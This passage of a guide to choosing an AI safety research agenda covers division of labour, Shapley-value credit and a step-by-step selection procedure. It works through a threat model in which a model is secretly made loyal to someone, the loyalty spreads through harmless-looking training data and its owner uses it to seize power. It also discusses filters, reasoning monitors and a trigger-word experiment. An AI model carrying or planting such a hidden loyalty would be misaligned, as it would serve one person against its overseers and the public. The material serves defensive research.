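The 65% depends on the two agendas succeeding or failing independently. Kitcher made the simpler assumption that at most one method can succeed, which would give 50% + 30% = 80%. But B might succeed only in cases where A succeeds too. Then the group would have a 50% chance of success and should have put everyone on A. Dividing the group equally is better than putting everyone on A if there is less than a 20% chance that both agendas succeed.

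Some AI safety agendas would probably fail in the same circumstances. If powerful AI arrives before researchers are ready, a new training method and a new monitoring method could both fail. The field gains more by adding an agenda that would fail for different reasons, such as rules that delay the release of dangerous models.

Agendas can also depend on each other. If preventing a catastrophe required both A and B, ten people on each would succeed 15% of the time, and twenty on A with none on B would never succeed. So before the student uses this model to choose a neglected agenda, she has to decide whether it could work in place of the popular one or whether both have to succeed.

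Nobody knows the real probabilities either. Kitcher replies that scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using one method, and that his model only makes this precise. That seems reasonable for chemistry, where people can see which methods have worked before, but safety researchers have much less evidence of this kind. The model still gives them a good reason to ask how many people already work on an agenda, even if they can't work out the ideal number.

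### When several people claim the same result

Suppose a researcher needed all three of a university group, BlueDot and MATS to enter the field. Each can truthfully claim that the field would have one fewer researcher without it. A donor who adds up their reports will count three researchers instead of one.

The same mistake can lead people to choose badly. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example from Rohin Shah in which Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice expects Bob to give to the expensive project, she can add 15 units by joining him, but only 10 by funding a cheaper one. Bob reasons the same way, so together they achieve 15 units instead of the 20 they could have achieved by funding the two cheaper projects.

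Sempere proposes dividing the credit with Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Each person gets credit for the value they add to the people before them, averaged over every possible order of the people. For the expensive project, whoever comes second completes it and gets all 15 units, so Alice and Bob average 7.5 each. That is less than the 10 units from a cheap project, so they would now both choose the cheap projects.

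Shapley values divide the credit for a result among the people who contributed to it, and the shares always add up to the total. They give Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for inventing calculus, whereas each man's counterfactual impact was zero because the other would have invented it anyway.

The method can greatly change who gets credit for a job. Suppose a post produces 100 units and has three equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing. Any one of them could turn it down without changing the result, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere gives each applicant 8.33 units and the organisation 75. This supports Kidd's view that the field should value people who create new posts.

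But people can make worse choices if they pick the option with the largest Shapley value. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the expensive project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she credits herself with only 7.5 of the 15, she will fund the other option and waste Bob's money.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that Bob's payment is now a fact about the world, like the price of computing power, so Alice should no longer share the credit with him. She then gets the full 15 units, the same as her counterfactual impact. But a large funder may do better to agree on a plan with other donors than to treat their behaviour as fixed, because they watch what it does and adjust their later grants.

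A similar mistake could affect the student's choice of experiment. The first experiment is worth 3 units, but another team will do it whether or not she does. The second is worth 1 unit, and nobody else will do it. If she credits herself with half the value of the first, she will count it as 1.5 units and choose it, so the world will get 3 units in total. If she chose the second instead, the world would get 4, because the other team would still do the first.

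The results also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere gives an invented example of a charity that reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 for the same work if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. The calculation also becomes unmanageable with many participants, since even 20 can form more than a million different groups.

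Shapley values are therefore more useful for dividing credit afterwards than for deciding what to do. A donor could use them to compare the university group, BlueDot and MATS without counting the researcher three times. For each project, the student should compare what would happen if she did it with what would happen if she didn't. She should also talk to the other people involved when their plans depend on hers.

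### When safety research does harm

Research meant to improve safety can make the world more dangerous, as some people fear WebGPT did by leading to ChatGPT. The student's research could therefore turn out worse than work that someone else would have done anyway.

Safety research could raise the overall risk, for example by making a company more willing to release a risky model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company releases a model, and the release would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 2%. A new safety method then cuts the danger of a release to 4%, but makes the company 80% likely to go ahead. The overall risk rises to 3.2%, even though the method works.

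If the company would have released the model anyway, the same method cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Whether the research helps or harms depends on what the company would have done without it, which the researcher may have no way of knowing.

80,000 Hours rejects "someone else would do it if I didn't" as a general excuse for doing risky work. The replacement might be less effective, or might not exist. Also, most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their consequences forbid harming someone who is about to suffer the same harm anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them.

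The excuse is especially dangerous when many people can use it at once. Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of a harmful AI model. The first copy does all 10 million units of damage, so each person can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they caused all the harm. With Shapley values, each is responsible for a million units.

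The student could face a small version of this problem when she publishes. To test her filter, she has to find data that gets harmful traits past it, and someone could use the same data to plant a secret loyalty in a model. She may believe that another team will publish something similar within months. Before relying on that, she should ask the other team about its plans, since it may be waiting to see what she does.

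## A procedure for choosing a research agenda

The physics student can choose a research agenda in eight steps, which take about two and a half weeks of full-time work:

1. Write down how a catastrophe could happen, without looking anything up (half a day).
2. Mark the steps she can't defend (an hour).
3. Read to fill the most important gap (a week).
4. List the agendas that could prevent the catastrophe (a day).
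5. Write a theory of change for each (a day).
6. Estimate how much good she would do by working on each (an hour).
7. Try out the most promising one (up to a week).
8. Set a date to review the choice.

The steps come from people who have found them useful, but there is no evidence yet that someone who follows all eight chooses better.

### Writing before reading

In *Learning By Writing* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how he forms opinions on unfamiliar subjects. He reads one to three prominent pieces on each side, then writes down a bold answer long before he is qualified to have one. He lists its weaknesses, reads about one of them, revises his answer and repeats. When he asked whether life had steadily improved throughout history, he first wrote that it had. He soon tried arguing that hunter-gatherers got important things right that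 people still haven't matched, and he now thinks both answers are wrong. Writing early showed him that he needed to read about hunter-gatherers more than to see another chart of the last few hundred years.

Banerjee suggests doing this for AI risk with a blank document and no references. The student already knows the basic arguments, so she closes her browser and writes down one threat model:

1. An AI company has its current model write most of the training data for the next one.
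2. Someone has secretly made the current model loyal to them.
3. The loyalty passes to the next model through data that looks harmless.
4. The company releases the new model without noticing.
5. Governments and companies give the model important work, and the person it is loyal to uses it to seize power.

People often overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, people rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their grasp of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta. A threat model also explains how something works, so the student will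 probably overestimate her understanding of it too.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may also feel they know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI. That is a good reason for her not to use a chatbot until she has finished.

She also has to explain how each thing happens. People easily confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out.

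### Filling the most important gap

The student writes "sorry" beside each step she can't defend, as Shlegeris recommends. She is relying on other people for steps 2 and 5, but step 3 worries her more. The model's preference in the owl experiment was visible, but a secret loyalty has to stay hidden until its owner gives a signal. She doesn't know whether a hidden trait would spread.

She reads about step 3 first because the answer could change her choice and she might find it within a week. Step 5 matters just as much, but a week of reading wouldn't settle it. Karnofsky chooses his reading in a similar way, skipping around in books and papers to look for whatever is most likely to change his mind.

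On a question this narrow, she can also check the evidence herself. In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), Karnofsky recommends occasionally setting aside trust in other people and studying a question until you can keep up with the experts on it. He did this for the claim that handing out insecticide-treated bed nets is a cheap way to prevent malaria. He found limits to the rigorous trials usually cited to show that nets save lives. In some of them, staff had visited homes every day or week to make sure people were using the nets. The most recent had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Some figures that seemed to show nets reducing malaria came from a model that assumed nets have this effect.

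The case for nets mostly held up, but Karnofsky now knew what could undermine it, such as mosquitoes becoming resistant to the insecticide.

The student repeats the owl experiment on a small model. She then trains a model to favour owls only when a prompt contains a certain word, and checks whether this conditional preference spreads too. Suppose the ordinary preference spreads in every run and the conditional one spreads in two runs out of ten. She still doesn't know whether a secret loyalty would spread in a large model, but she has a reason to take the idea seriously.

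Karnofsky can't do this often, and says that 99% of what he believes rests on some form of trust. He uses these investigations partly to decide whom to trust. When people reason well about the part he has checked, he gives their opinions more weight on the rest. The student can now read what several researchers have written about hidden traits and see who noticed the limits of the owl experiment. She might underrate an expert on monitoring who has never looked at hidden traits, a kind of mistake Karnofsky warns about.

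She can test her understanding by predicting what a senior researcher would say. Banerjee suggests choosing someone who has published a lot and spending about five hours a week reading their work closely. She could write down how that person would answer five questions about hidden traits, then look up the answers or ask. If she predicts the conclusions but gets the reasons wrong, she has learned the person's opinions without understanding them.

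Another test is to argue against herself for a page. She writes that hidden traits aren't worth a year of anyone's time, because a company could avoid the problem by never training a model on data from another model with the same base model. To answer this, she would have to find out how often companies reuse a base model and what it would cost them to stop. She hadn't thought of that, so she adds another "sorry" and asks someone who works at an AI company.

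### Listing agendas and writing a theory of change for each

*The shortest path between Scylla and Charybdis* recommends the same order for choosing an alignment agenda: build your own model of the threat, then ask what each approach assumes and how it is supposed to help. The student can find most of the technical options in Arb Research's list, which also gives a rough number of staff for each. These four could interrupt her threat model:

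| Agenda | What would happen if it went as well as possible | Estimated staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Companies would remove whatever carries the loyalty before training | 10–50 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | Companies would catch the model planning to act on the loyalty | 10–100 |
| Defending against planted data | Companies would detect data that someone had added on purpose | 5–20 |
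| Studying odd behaviour to learn how models generalise | Companies could predict which traits a dataset would pass on | 5–20 |

She fills in the middle column by asking how the project would help if it went as well as possible. Shlegeris put this question to a researcher who couldn't answer it. She crosses out filtering, even though it was her own project, because it didn't work in the owl experiment.

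Arb Research leaves out most policy work, so she should add policy options of her own, such as a law requiring companies to record which model wrote their training data. Dickens reviewed possible projects in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* and focused on policy advocacy over technical research, mainly because far fewer people work on advocacy.

For each remaining agenda, the student writes about a page on how the work would lead to a safer outcome. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which tried to map the main disagreements about AI risk in one large diagram, suggested four sets of questions for this. What would success look like, and how would it reduce the risk? What does the agenda assume about future AI? How long will it take, and does that depend on more money? What effects would partial success have, including on AI capabilities?

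Here are her answers for two projects:

| | A better monitor for written reasoning | A way to predict which traits will spread |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Companies catch a disloyal model before it acts | Companies reject dangerous data before training on it |
| Assumption about future AI | Models will still write down the reasoning that matters | Models will still learn from text that other models wrote |
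| Time needed | A year | A year for a first version, if it is possible at all |
| Partial success | The monitor catches ordinary bad behaviour | Researchers understand why a shared base model matters |
| Possible harm | Companies trust the monitor too much | Someone uses the method to plant a loyalty |

The prediction project needs a theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. UK AISI asks for work of this kind in its *Learning Theory* agenda.

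People often struggled to answer the mapping project's questions about well-known agendas. They couldn't tell, for example, which part of the alignment problem one prominent agenda was supposed to solve. A researcher who answered the questions for an agenda on brain-like AI said the work would help mainly if developers built brain-like AI. But he didn't need to show that this was the most likely future, because the field could prepare for several.

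A theory of change can also take more time than it saves. Agricultural research teams have used theories of change for years. Thornton, Cramer and colleagues found in *Theories of Change for Transformation* that most of the major benefits came from what teams learned about their own projects. They also found it hard to keep the process both useful and quick. A one-page theory of change is enough for the student to notice that her monitor would be useless if models stopped writing down their reasoning.

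### A rough score

She can now compare the two projects by multiplying four estimates:

score = chance that the threat model holds × chance of success × value of success × chance that nobody else would do it in time

The last estimate is her counterfactual baseline, and "nobody else" includes AI research agents.

She gives her threat model a 50% chance of being right about how a loyalty could spread. This estimate doesn't include how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be. Both affect the value of preventing one, so they belong in the third estimate. She measures value in arbitrary units and thinks a prediction method would be worth three times as much as a monitor, because companies could use the method before a dangerous model existed.

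| Project | Threat model holds | Success | Value | Nobody else in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 50% | 50% | 10 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Prediction method | 50% | 10% | 30 | 90% | 1.35 |
| Prediction method, with a lower chance of success | 50% | 3% | 30 | 90% | 0.405 |

The prediction method scores almost three times as high as the monitor if its chance of success is 10%, but lower than the monitor if that chance is 3%. The projects tie at about 3.7%. Hardly anyone can tell a 10% chance from a 3% chance on a problem nobody has solved.

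The other estimates matter just as much, because she multiplies them all. The projects also tie if the prediction method is worth 11 units instead of 30, or if the chance that nobody else would do it in time is 33% instead of 90%. Smaller errors in two estimates can together reverse the ranking. If the chance of success is really 6% and the value is 18 units, the prediction method scores 0.486, slightly less than the monitor.

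She is almost equally likely to make a difference with either project. For the monitor, the chance that the threat model holds, she succeeds and nobody else would have done it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. For the prediction method, it is 4.5%. The monitor feels much safer because she would have a 50% chance of finishing it, so she is much more likely to have something to show for a year's work.

She should also assume her own attempt worked when estimating how likely others would be to solve the problem in time. If a newcomer can solve it in a year, it was probably easier than it looked, and someone else is more likely to solve it too. Her 90% may therefore be too high.

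### What a cheap test is worth

Suppose the student thinks 10% and 3% are equally likely to be correct. Her best estimate is then 6.5%, which gives the prediction method a score of 0.88, so she should still choose it.

With a test that showed which figure was right, she would choose the prediction method if it was 10% and the monitor if it was 3%. Her average score would be (1.35 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.925, about 5% more than without the test. If she has a year, the test would be worth up to two or three weeks of it.

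No short test is that reliable, so hers should take less time. She writes down a simple rule for predicting which of ten traits will pass between two small models, then trains the models and checks its predictions. If the rule does no better than guessing, she lowers her estimate only a little, because most first attempts fail. She would lower it more if she couldn't think of a second rule to try.

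In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) recommends that beginners do several throwaway projects of one to five days and spend at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. When a reader asked how long to spend comparing agendas before starting, he replied that a weekend project is a much better way to find out whether the work suits you than a lot of reading. He added that trying things helps less if your main concern is whether an agenda has a good theory of change. So a student needs to write a page assessing the agenda as well as spend a week on experiments.

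### Personal fit

Two people can fill in the same table and rightly choose different projects. Someone who is good at mathematics might have a 10% chance of finding the prediction method, while a good engineer who knows little mathematics might have a 3% chance, so the engineer should work on the monitor. The student is better at mathematics than at coding, which gives her some reason to use the higher figure, but she should ask someone who has worked with her whether they agree.

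Karnofsky suggests a test of fit for working on open-ended questions about AI strategy. The person takes a free day and sees whether they can do at least two hours of solid work on the question. If they can, they find four weeks and see whether they do about 60 hours. He expects most people to stop early, and thinks trying the work is a better way to judge fit than guessing from qualifications. The test would also suit a vague technical problem.

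*Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* suggests that people could worry less about a particular goal and try to become very good at something that suits them. Karnofsky compares a project manager who wants a job at an effective altruist organisation with one who just wants to be good at managing projects. Twenty years later, those organisations may not need project managers, but a new job may need the same skills. The argument is weaker for someone who expects AI to do most research within a few years. But if the student becomes good at turning vague worries into questions that people or AI agents can answer, she could use that skill in almost any agenda.

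She might also learn faster working on a small agenda. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his early success was mostly luck, because he entered interpretability when it was tiny and about to grow. People who join a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced members, but it is hard to predict which tiny fields are about to grow.

### Rare successes and the hardest problems

The value of a research project can be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outcomes account for most of the average. Suppose a successful prediction method has a 90% chance of being worth 10 units and a 10% chance of being worth 210. Its average value is then 30 units, 21 of which come from the rare case. The student should therefore think hard about what would make the rare case happen, such as every large developer adopting her method.

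A funder who pays for fifty such projects can expect about five to succeed. The student has only one, and will probably have no result after a year. If she then can't get another job in AI safety, the field also loses whatever she would have done later. The score doesn't include that risk, so she should subtract something for it unless she has savings, a patient funder or a smaller result she can publish along the way.

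tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, is frank about this cost. tsvibt worked on these problems for about a decade and warns that people who take them on will probably get less funding, mentorship and collaboration. They can make up for some of this with work whose value is easier to see, and should always leave themselves a way out. tsvibt thinks it's fine to decide that the price is too high, and much healthier than taking a vaguely related job and pretending that it addresses the hard problem.

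For those who still want to try, tsvibt's most practical advice is to invent complete proposals for safe AI and work out exactly why each would fail, and to do this five or ten times as often as seems natural. Beginners should start with whole proposals because, if they work on only one part, they can keep moving the difficulty into the others. For example, the student might propose that companies always use a new base model. This would fail if only one base model were good enough to compete, so she would learn that her solution depends on companies being able to switch models and stay competitive. After each failure, she should ask what it rules out more generally.

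tsvibt also recommends reading only a little of the existing work and deferring as little as possible on the questions that determine what you investigate. That would be bad advice for most newcomers, who need to learn how to do research at all. It makes more sense for the few who want to replace the field's assumptions.

People disagree about whether quick experiments help with the hardest problems. *The Plan* argues that trying things repeatedly works only if you understand the goal well enough to tell when you are getting closer. A company can test many changes to its website without becoming profitable if it measures the wrong thing. The student can check whether a trait has spread, so quick experiments will help her. If she wanted to know what it means for an AI to be loyal, she might need to think for longer first.

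### Invented numbers, good mentors and curiosity

The numbers in the score are invented, and someone who already prefers the prediction method can easily raise its value from 10 to 30. The student can make this harder by writing down her estimates before multiplying them, and by asking someone who dislikes the project to make their own. If their scores differ, they can find which estimate causes the difference and argue about it. In her case it is probably the chance of success, which she can investigate.

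She would make these guesses even without a score. If she chose the monitor because it was more likely to work, she would be assuming, without noticing, that the prediction method wasn't valuable or neglected enough to make up for its lower chance of success. But the score can't show that a project scoring 1.35 is better than one scoring 1.1. When scores are this close, she should treat them as equal and choose by mentor, fit or interest. The score is most useful for ruling out projects that score ten times lower than the rest.

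A good mentor might choose a research problem at least as well as she could. Nanda tells beginners who can't yet judge research problems to "find a way to cheat", for example by getting a problem from a mentor. For a first project of three months, doing so is probably better than spending two and a half weeks on this procedure. She still has to choose the mentor, though, and could spend an hour writing a theory of change for each candidate's agenda. Her estimates also depend on who supervises her. If her chance of finding the prediction method is 10% with a mentor who knows learning theory and 3% without one, she should work on it only if she gets that mentor.

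Following one's curiosity has worked for some researchers, and a curious person will put up with more failure. But people whose curiosity led nowhere rarely write about it, and nobody has compared researchers who followed their curiosity with those who first estimated the value of their work. The student could use the scores to make a shortlist, then pick the project she keeps thinking about when she isn't working. She would lose little if the scores were close, and she might work harder.

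The procedure can also become a way to avoid starting. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends a shorter one: choose the danger you most want to prevent, find one to three promising ways to prevent it, and offer specific help to the people already working on them. One reader had spent so long ranking dangers and solutions that they suggested listing the top five and rolling dice to pick one. Choosing at random is reasonable once the bad options have been ruled out. Other readers pointed out that working unpaid requires savings, and that people with families to support may only manage it part-time.

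### When to change direction

Before the student starts, she should write down what would make her stop, so that she can't quietly lower the standard later. For the prediction method, she might decide to review the project after eight weeks and drop it if her predictions of which traits will spread are still no better than guessing. She should also stop if companies begin using different base models for old and new systems, or if another team publishes a method that works.

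In *My research process*, Nanda suggests looking for the fastest way to find out if the project is doomed. The student should therefore check in the first month whether her results on small models carry over to large ones. Nanda also recommends a weekly review, with questions such as what the goal is, what has taken the most time and what is still confusing. He keeps these reviews separate from the work so that he isn't constantly wondering whether he should be doing something else.

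Changing direction takes time. Suppose the student has 26 weeks left and would need five of them to learn a new topic. That would leave 21 weeks for the new project, so it would have to do about 24% more good per week than her current one to be worth the change. The weeks she has already spent matter only for what she learned from them.

If her mentor disagrees about stopping, she should show the mentor the conditions she wrote down at the start and ask which of them was wrong. Nanda thinks mentors usually have better general judgement, but that the person doing the work knows much more about the specific problem and can sometimes make the better decision.

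Some people keep working on a project long after it has failed, while others change topics too often to learn much. The student has already given up filtering, so if she also wants to drop the prediction method after a bad week, she should probably wait for the review date.
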